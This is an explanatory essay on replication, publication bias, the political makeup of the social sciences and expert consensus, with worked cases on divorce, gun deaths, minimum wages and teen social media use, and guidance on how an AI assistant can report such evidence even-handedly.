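Fields differ in how easily outsiders can check their findings. Miske and colleagues obtained data for 54% of political science papers and 39% of economics papers, but for less than 15% of papers in the other fields combined. Among the papers they could test, about 83% in political science, 72% in economics and 65% elsewhere reproduced at least approximately. Part of the reason may be that journals in economics and political science more often require authors to share data.

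### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication is stronger evidence against a finding when the replication had high power. At 50% power, the 100 hypotheses gave 10 true positives and 4 false ones. If other researchers repeat all 14 studies, again with 50% power, about 5 of the true findings will fail to replicate, and so will nearly all of the 4 false ones. More than half of the failures will therefore be true findings. If the replications had 99% power, almost none of the true findings would fail, so a failure would be strong evidence against the original claim.

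A successful replication is informative even when power is modest. In the same example, an average of 5 true findings and 0.2 false ones pass both tests, so about 96% of the findings that replicate are true, compared with 71% of those that pass a single test. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make this point in reply to Ioannidis in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*.

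SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original one, but the original estimates were often too high. With 545 people, the median sample in the replications, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. A failed replication in SCORE is therefore good evidence that the effect is smaller than originally reported, but weaker evidence that there is no effect.

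A replication may also get a different result because circumstances have changed. Tyner and colleagues imagine repeating a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as an example. The new team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. If the result differs, the original claim may have been false, or it may have been true only of a popular new president in 2009.

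Replication protects against luck and selective reporting, but it doesn't show that the original interpretation was correct, because the same confounder can be present every time. In cities where richer children are more likely to join the after-school club, researchers could find the same nine-point gap in arrests a hundred times, even though the club has no effect.

### How an assistant should use single studies

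An assistant should base its answer on a body of evidence where one exists, and make clear when a finding comes from a single new paper. On the question about police and homicide, it should be more confident about the direction of the effect, which several research designs support, than about one paper's estimate of 0.06 to 0.1 homicides per officer.

Citing a meta-analysis only partly solves the problem of unreliable findings. If journals print mainly significant results, a meta-analysis averages studies that tend to overstate the effect, and adding more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*, re-examined over 68,000 meta-analyses from four fields with methods that try to correct for this bias. The correction cut the median probability that an effect existed from 99.9% to 29.7% in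 economics and from 98.9% to 55.7% in psychology. Assuming the effects were real, the uncorrected averages were about 2.2 times too large in economics and 1.4 times too large in psychology.

Corrections for selective publication are uncertain, because real differences between studies can produce the same patterns in the data. An assistant should still prefer meta-analyses that attempt a correction, and give extra weight to large registered reports, whose results didn't affect whether they were published.

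When only one study is available, an assistant should expect the true effect to be smaller than the reported one, and it can say that first estimates usually shrink. In SCORE, the replication found a smaller effect for about 80% of papers. Cutting every estimate in half would be too crude, because the effects shrank so little in existing data. The assistant should also avoid basing a precise prediction on one first estimate.

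An assistant should also search for retractions (a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper) and failed replications, especially of famous findings. A language model's training data probably includes many textbooks and news stories that describe a famous finding, and far fewer that mention its failed replication. Where possible, the assistant should check the papers themselves. In an otherwise careful article on SCORE, the New York Times wrote that all five teams got roughly the original result in about 57% of the robustness trials. That figure is the share of individual reanalyses that got roughly the original result. All the analysts did so in only 23% of the studies.

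No simple test can replace this work. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a paper whose numbers reproduce perfectly may still fail to replicate with new data. Forecasters correctly predicted the results of SCORE's replications about three-quarters of the time, so doubting every finding equally would also be a mistake.

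### Citing the replication crisis selectively

People can dismiss any study they dislike by saying that "half of social science doesn't replicate." Someone on the right may say this about a study of discrimination, and someone on the left about a study of the harms of welfare. In both cases, the claim is a good reason to be cautious about a single paper but a poor reason to reject a finding that many independent studies support.

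A user who dismisses one paper because of the replication crisis, and then cites another that found the opposite, has to explain why the second is more reliable. It may have a larger sample, or its authors may have registered their plan in advance. If the user can't name any such difference, the crisis is a reason to doubt both papers. Doubt about a claim also doesn't make its opposite likely. In SCORE, replications of only 24 of the 274 claims, or about 9%, produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

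*Has the liberal bias in psychology contributed to the replication crisis?* (Singal, 2019) describes two studies that failed to replicate. One reported that subtle cues made African-American professionals feel unwelcome, and the other that looking at erotic centrefolds led students to rate other nude people as less attractive. Raters in a later project classed the first study's conclusion as liberal and the second's as conservative. An assistant that mentions the failed replication when a user asks about one of these studies should do the same for the other.

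### Do politically slanted findings replicate less often?

Some critics think that findings that suit the left deserve extra suspicion, because most social scientists are on the left. An article excerpted by Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities, suggests that a lack of political diversity is an overlooked cause of social psychology's failures. *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research* (Honeycutt and Jussim, 2020) describes the mechanisms that critics have proposed, such as researchers being too sceptical of results that challenge liberal positions and exaggerating effects that favour those positions. Ioannidis's formula gives this argument some support, since prejudice in a field makes false results more likely to be published.

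If reviewers accept weak studies when the message is liberal, studies with liberal messages should replicate less often. The psychologist Diego Reinero and his colleagues tested this prediction in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (2020). The team included researchers who expected different answers, and they registered their methods in advance. They used 194 psychology articles that other researchers had already tried to replicate. A politically balanced group of six doctoral students rated how liberal or conservative each abstract was, and a politically varied sample of Americans then did the same.

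Neither set of ratings showed a link between the direction of the slant and replication, regardless of the raters' politics. The strength of the original statistical evidence did consistently predict which findings would replicate.

The researchers found modest evidence that strongly slanted findings, whether liberal or conservative, replicated less often. In the early version that Singal describes, such findings were 34% less likely to replicate when the students rated the slant, but only 6% less likely when the public did. This wide gap suggests the estimate is unreliable. At most, the evidence justifies a little more caution about results that would please liberals or conservatives.

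An assistant therefore has no good reason to discount either liberal or conservative findings as a group. But this is one study of one field, and the comparison rests on a minority of the 194 findings, because most had little or no political slant. The study also covered only articles that somebody had chosen to replicate, which may not be typical of psychology.

*Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, a Scientific American article by members of the team, claims more in its title than they tested. Replication can begin only after a finding is published, so a replication rate can't reveal whether researchers left an unwelcome result unpublished or never asked the question that would have produced it. A finding can also replicate perfectly even when its authors describe it in a way that favours one side.

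## What does expert agreement show when experts lean one way politically?

Most people cannot check the research on policing or wages themselves, so they ask what most experts think. But most social scientists are on the left, and a conservative may wonder why their agreement should persuade people who don't share their politics. The answer depends on why expert agreement counts as evidence.

### The case for deferring to experts

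Agreement among experts is powerful evidence if they know more about their subject than other people do, judge independently, and don't share the same errors. Suppose that each of 11 experts has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that as a group of independent judges grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong.

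But suppose that all 11 formed their opinion by reading the same study, which has a 70% chance of being right. They will agree unanimously, and they will still be wrong 30% of the time. A partial overlap does almost as much damage. If n experts estimate a quantity and the correlation between their errors is r, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

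With a correlation of 0.25, a hundred experts are worth about 3.9 independent ones, and a million are worth no more than 4.

Experts usually do know more about their subject than other people, but their expertise covers less than people assume. A criminologist knows more than most people about how many homicides an officer prevents, but has no special authority on whether a life saved is worth the extra low-level arrests.

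Researchers rarely form their views entirely independently, because they train in the same departments, read the same journals and review one another's papers. This does little harm when the evidence comes from many sources, as it does for smoking and lung cancer. The number of independent lines of evidence therefore matters more than the number of experts.

Shared politics could make the third premise false. If it pushes experts' errors in one direction, asking more experts with the same politics won't cancel out those errors.

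### How far left are the social sciences?

In American surveys from the 2000s, 58–66% of social science professors called themselves liberal and 5–8% conservative, according to Duarte, Crawford and colleagues in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015). In psychology the figures were 84% and 8%. In a 2010 Gallup poll, about twice as many Americans called themselves conservative as liberal.

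The ratio of Democrats to Republicans differs greatly between fields. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022), in *Political Language in Economics*, cite a 2005 study of voter registration in California that found 2.8 Democrats for every Republican in economics, 6.5 in political science, 10.5 in anthropology and 44 in sociology. These figures are about twenty years old and come from one state, so they are a rough guide at best.

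Duarte and colleagues, none of whom identifies as conservative, argue that this uniformity distorts research. Researchers may build liberal assumptions into their questions, avoid topics with unwelcome answers, and describe both liberals and conservatives inaccurately. For example, in a 2010 study of "denial of environmental realities", agreeing that the Earth has "plenty of natural resources" that we can learn to develop counted as a sign of denial. But the study never defined "plenty", so a person could agree without denying any fact. Replication would not expose the problem if the other researchers shared the assumption.

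Duarte and colleagues think the problem mainly affects research on subjects that matter to the political left, such as race, gender and inequality, and research on conservatives. They don't suggest that most studies are wrong, even in those areas.

The journal published 33 commentaries on the article. Writing on the authors' behalf in *Political diversity in social psychology*, Crawford (2015) reports that no commentator denied that political uniformity can "in principle" distort a field's conclusions. That is a modest point of agreement, and the commentators disagreed much more about whether recruiting conservatives would help. Andrew Gelman and Neil Gross had seen no evidence that more politically diverse fields generally produce better research. Peter Ditto and his colleagues pointed out that liberals and conservatives are both biased, often more so as they become more sophisticated, which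 is a reason not to rely too heavily on the first premise. Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen objected that US Democrats are moderate by global and historical standards, so a surplus of them doesn't show a leftward bias. That is a fair objection to the label, but people who share moderate views can also share blind spots.

Experiments provide more direct evidence that politics affects what reviewers accept. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two. In the 1970s, psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists that were identical except for the result. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher marks to the version in which the activists had better well-being than other students. More recently, Norwegian researchers rated a fictitious study's design higher when its conclusion suited the left. Neither experiment shows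 how much such preferences change a whole body of research, and Reinero and his colleagues found that liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones.

### One dataset and 73 teams

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) examined how much experts agree when they work separately. In the study, 161 researchers in 73 teams tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. All the teams received the same survey data from 31 countries, in which people had said whether the government should provide things like health care, pensions and jobs. Each team first reproduced results from a well-known study that had found little support for the hypothesis, then designed its own analysis and submitted the plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of their results,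 so nobody needed a striking finding.

The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter were negative and statistically significant, 17% were positive and significant, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and said the data could not test it in 12. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their attitudes to immigration predicted what they found, and about 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

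Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, finds this less alarming than it sounds. The teams could choose among six social policies and different measures of immigration, so they were really testing several hypotheses. Most of the estimates were close to zero, and many of the differences were between estimates from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to see what happens in a common situation, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They weren't looking for the best test of the hypothesis.

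Engzell's points help explain the spread, but a reader who saw only one team's paper could still have reached any of three conclusions. The analysts in SCORE agreed somewhat more often, reaching the original conclusion in 74% of their reanalyses.

### Did the teams' politics affect their results?

Before the teams saw the data, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Nearly half chose 5 or 6, the most relaxed options, while only 7.7% chose 1 or 2 and nobody chose 0. The economist George Borjas and Nate Breznau, who had helped lead the original study, used these answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration.

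The average estimate was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderates and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. These differences are small relative to the spread of estimates, the middle 80% of which ran from −0.071 to 0.052. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines, skills and experience, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085 (p = 0.008). The larger gap is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

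Five choices accounted for about two-thirds of this gap, including which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals minus departures. No single choice mattered much, but some combinations tended to give extreme results, and teams with strong views were more likely to use them. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the methods but not the results, rated the moderate teams highest for quality and the pro-immigration teams lowest.

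Borjas and Breznau argue that the original study found no such link because its main analysis adjusted for the teams' choices of method. If politics affects results through those choices, adjusting for them removes the effect, just as adjusting for school attendance could remove the effect of the after-school club.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. The adjustment for academic discipline had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the ideology hypothesis. (If a team is the only one in its category, adjusting for that category leaves nothing to compare it with.) When Auspurg and Brüderl put those teams back, the link was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post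 that sides with the critics, reports that they found a significant link in only three of the 84 versions of the analysis they tried. The post also stresses that the link appears only after the adjustment for discipline, and that the original paper never explains why discipline would have hidden it.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Breznau and Borjas (2026) reply that nothing in the critique warrants a correction. They add that the critics have rechecked more than ten studies and declared every one fragile, which suggests a bias of another kind. Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 versions of their own analysis and found a link in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. So two pairs of experts have analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions about whether experts tend to find what they expect.

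The critics' objection is serious, because an effect that depends on four of 71 teams is weak evidence. The study is also poorly suited to detecting an effect of anti-immigration views, since only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and a team counted if even one member held such views. It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration would want. A commenter on the blog post says some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. An assistant should therefore not cite this study as proof that researchers' politics drive their results, or cite its failure to find a robust link as proof that politics is harmless.

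### Do economists divide along party lines?

Economics is a better place to look, because it has more Republicans than the other social sciences. The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center runs a regular survey of leading economists, formerly known as the IGM panel. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed its first 80 questions, which went to 41 economists at seven top departments. Only 6% of answers opposed the majority view, and nobody opposed it on 32 questions. Economists were much less likely to be uncertain or to dissent on subjects with a large academic literature. Gordon and Dahl found no sign of liberal and conservative camps.

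But their definition of consensus was generous. One statement predicted that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise economic growth by at least 1 percent in 2012. Of the panel, 54% disagreed, 41% were uncertain and nobody agreed, which counted as a consensus. Some questions were also easy. In *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) call these "softball" items and give as examples the drawbacks of the gold standard and the impossibility of predicting the stock market.

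Van Gunten and colleagues reanalysed a longer run of the same survey with a method that can detect gradual differences as well as separate camps. Economists' answers on different subjects were correlated. Those who supported school vouchers, for example, were more likely to oppose laws against price gouging. Those who had worked for Republican administrations or right-leaning think tanks leaned further towards the free market, although there were only five of them. This left–right dimension explained 10–12% of the variation in answers, which is far more than chance would produce but still a small part.

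Economists' politics may also be related to the estimates they publish. Jelveh and colleagues trained a program to predict economists' politics from the phrases in their papers, using economists who had donated to campaigns or signed political petitions. They then compared these predictions with published results, including estimates of how strongly high earners' taxable income responds to tax rates. That response helps determine the best top tax rate, which would fall from 84% to 58% if the most right-wing author's estimate were used instead of the most left-wing author's.

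This is a correlation, and the cause could run either way. An economist who finds that high taxes do a lot of damage has a reason to become more conservative. But the correlation suggests that a large literature won't always stop economists from dividing along political lines, even if it usually reduces disagreement.

### What did the experts agree on?

A survey can ask experts about a fact, a cause or a policy, and their agreement on one is weak evidence about the others. An overwhelming majority of the Chicago panel agreed that President Obama's 2009 stimulus reduced unemployment. The panel was more divided and less certain about whether the stimulus's benefits exceeded its costs, a question that also requires a judgement about how much the jobs were worth and what else the money could have bought.

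People who quote surveys often confuse the policies experts support with what they believe the evidence shows. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a blog post that criticises Gordon and Dahl, mentions a survey in which 49.3% of economics professors opposed increasing the minimum wage. The question was about policy, but the result could easily be repeated as "half of economists think the minimum wage costs jobs", and then as "economists are split on whether jobs disappeared". A professor might oppose an increase because she would rather help poor families through the tax system, even if she expects few job losses. Another might expect some job losses but support the increase because many more workers would get a raise. The Chicago panel has asked separately whether a higher minimum wage is desirable and whether a $15 minimum would raise unemployment, and an assistant should cite whichever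 answer matches the user's question.

People on the left can make the same mistake by quoting economists who supported the federal stimulus after the 2008 crisis as evidence that it created jobs. Petitions are a particularly poor measure of expert agreement because they count only the people who agree with them. Economists signed petitions both for and against the stimulus.

### How an assistant should report a consensus

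An assistant that mentions a consensus should say who was asked, what they agreed on, how strongly, and what evidence they had. On the stimulus, it could answer: "In 2012, a panel of about 40 economists at leading US universities overwhelmingly agreed that the stimulus had lowered unemployment. They were less sure that it was worth the cost." It should then describe the research behind the judgement about unemployment, because the user can't tell from the panel's votes whether they were based on twenty good studies or one.

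An AI assistant should also not claim more about the experts than is known. People have called the Chicago panel ideologically diverse, but according to *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, one of its organisers said there was no public data on its members' political views.

If a user dismisses a consensus because academics are liberal, the assistant can ask how academics' politics could have produced it. Sometimes there is a plausible answer, as with the survey on environmental "denial". The objection is strongest when the subject is politically charged, nearly everyone in the field is on one side, and the conclusion depends on a few studies with loaded definitions. It is much weaker when experts agree on something that most of them would find politically inconvenient. For example, experts broadly agree that larger police forces reduce crime, a conclusion that tends to suit the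 right. If a liberal user dismisses that finding because the police like it, the assistant should likewise ask how police preferences could have produced it.

On many subjects, nobody has surveyed the experts. An assistant that writes "most economists agree" in such a case is guessing from the papers and articles in its training data, which may overrepresent the experts who write the most. It should instead say what most of the studies found and name the best ones so the user can check.

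## What can be said about four disputed findings?

Conservatives often cite the finding that children do better with two parents, and progressives often cite the finding that more guns go with more gun deaths. Economists with good data still disagree about minimum wages, and the argument over teenagers and social media doesn't divide people by party. Four questions apply to each finding: how large the pattern is, what the best studies on each side found, why informed people still disagree, and which policy conclusions the existing evidence is not enough to support.

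### Two parents or one

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Divorce Can Negatively Affect Children, Even Into Adulthood* (2026), almost a quarter of American children in 2000 lived with a single parent who had divorced, separated or never married, up from less than 2% before 1950. On average, these children do worse on many measures. The sociologists Sara McLanahan and Gary Sandefur reported in *Growing Up with a Single Parent* (1994) that, in one national survey, 29% of children who grew up apart from one parent dropped out of high school, compared with 13% of those who grew up with both. They adjusted these figures for race, parents' education and several other traits, but not for everything that makes couples split up, such as drinking, illness or violence.

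The best recent evidence that divorce itself does harm comes from Johnston, Jones and Pope (2025), in *Divorce, Family Arrangements, and Children's Adult Outcomes*. They used US tax and census records to compare siblings who had lived through the same divorce at different ages. A child who was 3 at the time spends 15 years of childhood with separated parents, while a sister who was 15 spends only three. Children who were younger at the divorce earned less as adults. The loss was about 6 percentiles for a divorce at age 1 and almost nothing for one at age 25, according to NBER's *Parental Divorce and Children's Long-Term Outcomes*. An early divorce also raised the risk of a teenage birth by roughly 60%, of incarceration by about 40% and of death by about 45%, in figures quoted by The Washington Stand's *New Study Details the Lifelong Impact of Divorce on Children*. (Early deaths are rare,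 so a 45% increase is still a small change in any one child's risk.)

A sibling study also provides some of the best evidence on the other side. The economists Anders Björklund and Marianne Sundström (2006) examined about 100,000 Swedish siblings born between 1948 and 1963. Children whose parents had separated got less education than other children, but the difference was no longer significant when Björklund and Sundström compared siblings with each other. They concluded that selection explained the pattern. Both studies could be right, because they cover different countries and decades, and the Swedish one looked only at education.

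Sibling studies can underestimate or overestimate the harm of divorce. A divorce affects every child in the family, and comparing siblings misses any harm they suffer equally. But later-born children, who spend longer with separated parents, tend to do slightly worse whether or not their parents divorce, so researchers who don't allow for birth order will exaggerate the harm. Some of the harm may also come from family problems that began before the divorce. Dasgupta, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Social and Health Outcomes around Divorce*, followed families in New Zealand's government records and found most outcomes stable before the parents separated, which is some evidence against this.

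Researchers also disagree about which part of a divorce harms children. Johnston and his co-authors, quoted in Maryland Today, call divorce a "bundle of treatments" because parents lose income, work longer hours and move to poorer neighbourhoods. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, points out that fathers work 16% more hours and mothers 8% more. Changes in income, neighbourhood and distance between parent and child account for 25% to 60% of the effects. The rest could come from losing a parent's daily attention, or from something nobody measured.

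No study can observe how the children of divorced parents would have fared if their parents had stayed married. Earlier research by the sociologist Paul Amato and his colleagues found that children whose parents fought a great deal were better off when the parents divorced, so divorce may help some children even if it harms children on average. The American study also covers only parents who married and then divorced, and about 40% of US births are to unmarried mothers.

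In *Breaking News*, the conservative blogger ptbwrites concludes from this finding that the country should invest more in keeping marriages strong. That requires a programme that works, but in Building Strong Families, a randomised trial with about 5,000 unmarried couples, those offered lessons in relationship skills were no more likely than the others to be together or married three years later. A progressive might prefer to replace the lost income, but that also needs evidence that it works. In another trial, Baby's First Years, poor mothers received $333 a month, and researchers found no clear benefit to their children's development by age four. Even if a programme worked, people would still have to decide how much a child's prospects should count against a parent's freedom to leave.

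An assistant could say: "Children raised by two parents do better on average, partly because families that stay together differ in other ways from those that don't. A large US study of siblings found that divorce itself lowers children's later earnings and raises some serious risks, though an older Swedish study found no clear effect on education. You can't tell from these averages whether a particular couple should stay together."

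### Guns, suicide and homicide

In recent years, guns have killed more than 40,000 Americans annually, and they are the leading cause of death between the ages of 1 and 19, according to Governing. In 2023, about 58% of gun deaths were suicides and 38% were homicides. Suicide and homicide need separate answers because they have different causes and mostly different victims. Total deaths matter too, because having fewer guns would reduce gun deaths without reducing total deaths if people killed themselves or each other in other ways instead.

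Across US states, the link between gun ownership and suicide is very clear. Matthew Miller and David Hemenway (2008) found that men killed themselves with a gun nearly four times as often, and women nearly eight times as often, in the states with the most guns as in those with the fewest. Suicides by other methods were about equally common in both groups. The link with homicide is weaker. Michael Siegel and his colleagues (2013) found that, across the 50 states over three decades, each extra percentage point of gun ownership was associated with a gun homicide rate about 0.9% higher.

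The strongest study of gun ownership and suicide followed 26 million adults in California for up to 12 years. David Studdert and his colleagues (2020) linked handgun purchases to death records and found that male owners died by suicide, by any method, at 3.3 times the rate of other men. Female owners did so at 7.2 times the rate of other women. To explain the men's figure by itself, a confounder such as depression would have to be about six times as common among male owners as among other men, and make suicide about six times as likely. Some people buy a gun because they are suicidal, and the risk was highest just after a first purchase. But more than half of the owners' gun suicides happened over a year after that purchase.

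A natural experiment in Israel supports the same conclusion. In 2006 the army stopped most soldiers from taking their rifles home at weekends. Suicides fell by about 40%. Most of the drop was in weekend suicides by firearm, and the weekday rate hardly changed.

Sceptics reply that a determined person will find another way, and that South Korea has very few guns but a much higher suicide rate than the United States. The comparison is a good reason not to treat guns as the main cause of suicide, but it provides little evidence about whether a gun makes a particular person's death more likely. Many suicidal crises are brief, attempts with a gun are unusually likely to be fatal, and most people who survive an attempt don't later die by suicide. No study of comparable quality has found that owning a gun leaves the risk of suicide unchanged.

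The evidence on homicide is more mixed. Studdert and his colleagues (2022) also studied Californians who owned no handgun, and found that those who lived with an owner were victims of homicide at 2.3 times the rate of those who didn't. Most of the extra victims shot at home by a partner were women. But some owners may have bought a gun because they already faced danger, or may have been more violent to begin with.

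Reverse causation is an even bigger problem in studies of whole cities and states, because people buy guns when crime rises. The criminologist Gary Kleck (2015) reviewed 41 studies of gun ownership and crime and argued that the better-designed ones generally found no effect, though this depends partly on his own judgment of which were better designed. Findings on carrying guns in public have changed over time. John Lott and David Mustard reported in 1997 that laws letting more people carry concealed guns reduced violent crime. In 2004, a National Research Council panel found the evidence too fragile to support a conclusion either way. John Donohue and his colleagues (2019) then estimated that violent crime was 13% to 15% higher ten years after states passed such laws.

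In January 2026 the research organisation RAND finished a decade of reviewing studies of gun laws (RAND, 2026). The review's last edition covers 207 studies and 18 types of policy, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026). RAND has given its highest rating to the evidence that laws on storing guns away from children reduce injuries and deaths among children, and to the evidence that stand-your-ground laws increase gun homicides (*Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, 2023). RAND researcher Andrew Morral told Arnold Ventures that there was moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides.

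Williams (2026), in *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report*, objects that Arnold Ventures, which pays for the review, is run by opponents of guns. That is a reason to check the review, but it doesn't identify an error. RAND has also disappointed supporters of gun control. Its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found the evidence inconclusive for red-flag laws and gun registration. It also found no adequate studies of arming school staff, an idea more popular on the right.

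The same review found far less evidence on defensive gun use, so nobody can compare a gun law's harms and benefits with much confidence. Even if somebody could, people would disagree about how much a right to self-defence should count against lives lost.

An assistant could say: "There is strong evidence that having a gun at home raises the risk of suicide for the people who live there. People who live with a gun owner are also more often victims of homicide, but it's harder to tell how much of the added risk comes from the guns, or how much guns raise murder rates across cities and states. What the law should be also depends on how much you value self-defence and the right to own a gun."

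### Minimum wages and jobs

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Since 2013, 30 states have raised their own minimums, to an average of $14.44 by 2025, while 20 have stayed at the federal level. The economist Arindrajit Dube compared the two groups in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*. Restaurant pay grew about 7.7% more in the states that raised their minimum. Restaurant jobs per resident grew 0.3% more, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 3% loss to a 3.6% gain.

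Simple theory predicts that employers will hire fewer people when labour costs more. But IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages* explains that employers with some power to set wages may keep pay low and put up with vacancies, in which case a higher minimum wage can increase employment. The effect on jobs therefore has to be measured.

*Minimum Wages and Employment* (Card and Krueger, 1993) used a telephone survey of 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Employment rose by 13% relative to Pennsylvania, where the minimum did not change. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* (Neumark and Wascher, 2000) repeated the comparison with payroll records from 230 restaurants and found a fall of 4.6%. It also found that employment changes varied three times as much in the survey as in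 the payroll records, which suggests that the survey answers were unreliable.

Card and Krueger then obtained official payroll data. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (1998), they found that employment growth in New Jersey was similar to or slightly faster than Pennsylvania's, and traced the conflicting result to a few Pennsylvania restaurants with the same owner. The official data don't support either the original 13% gain or the 4.6% loss. Because the comparison covers only two states, anything else that happened in one of them could also have affected the result.

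Later researchers pooled data on many minimum-wage increases. A 2010 study by Dube and two colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders and found no effect on restaurant jobs. Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2023), in *What's Across the Border?*, compared places within the same commuting zone, an area linked by travel to work, and found job losses. Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities*, reply that those losses come from the 1990s, when restaurant jobs were already falling behind in the states that raised their minimums, though the increases were few and small. Using data from 2000 onwards, they found minimal effects.

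A different method is to count jobs at each wage. After an increase, jobs below the new minimum disappear, and researchers check whether as many new ones appear just above it. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, Cengiz, Dube and colleagues did this for 138 state increases and found the number of low-wage jobs essentially unchanged over five years.

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reran the analysis and found that the result depends on dividing jobs by population. If a state loses 1% of its jobs and 1% of its residents, its jobs per resident don't change. When they held population constant or simply counted jobs, total employment fell by 0.5% to 1.4%. Restaurant employment fell by about 1% to 2% however they counted. The same objection applies to Dube's comparison of 30 states with 20, which also uses jobs per resident.

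But simply counting jobs can also mislead. If people leave a state because housing is expensive, jobs will leave with them, and the count will wrongly attribute that loss to the minimum wage. In one version of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's analysis, nearly two-thirds of the loss was in jobs paying at least $5 an hour above the new minimum. They suggest that minimum wages may drive some firms out of business, but those states' economies could also have been growing more slowly for other reasons.

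In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20, which provides a recent test of a large increase. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that employment was about 3.5% lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) estimates that pay rose by about 7%, and its two main methods imply that jobs fell by about 1.3% or 0.3%. The choice of comparison states explains much of the difference between Dube's two job estimates.

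In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Dube and Zipperer (2024) reviewed published research and found that job losses typically cancelled about 13% of the earnings workers could have gained. Dube and Neumark are both participants in this dispute, so neither of their summaries is neutral.

People can also accept similar estimates of job losses and disagree about the policy. Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) estimates that California lost about 18,000 jobs and argues that the policy was no big win for workers. The Sling accepts a similar estimate for the sake of argument, 27 jobs lost per 1,000 workers, and concludes that workers as a group are far better off. Customers also pay higher prices. Michael Reich of Berkeley told Fortune (2026) that the results were "nowhere as dire as predicted", and his study found that prices rose by about 1.5%. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast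 Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found a rise of 3.3% to 3.6% for restaurant food generally.

An assistant could say: "Past minimum wage increases in the US have raised pay for low-paid workers without causing large job losses overall. Economists still disagree about whether the effect on jobs is close to zero or a loss of a few percent in industries like fast food. A much higher minimum could lead to more job losses. Whether higher pay for many workers is worth some lost jobs is a value judgement."

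### Social media and teenagers

In 2011, 36% of girls in US high schools said in a government survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless in the past year. The figure was 57% in 2021 and 53% in 2023. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media, which spread among teenagers around when the rise began. A trend like this is weak evidence by itself, since many other things changed in the same years.

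Researchers have also disagreed about how strongly social media use is associated with poor mental health. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues (2022) reanalysed some of the same data, looking at social media instead of all screen use and at girls separately, and found correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.2. Both results can be correct, because watching television with the family probably affects a girl differently from using Instagram.

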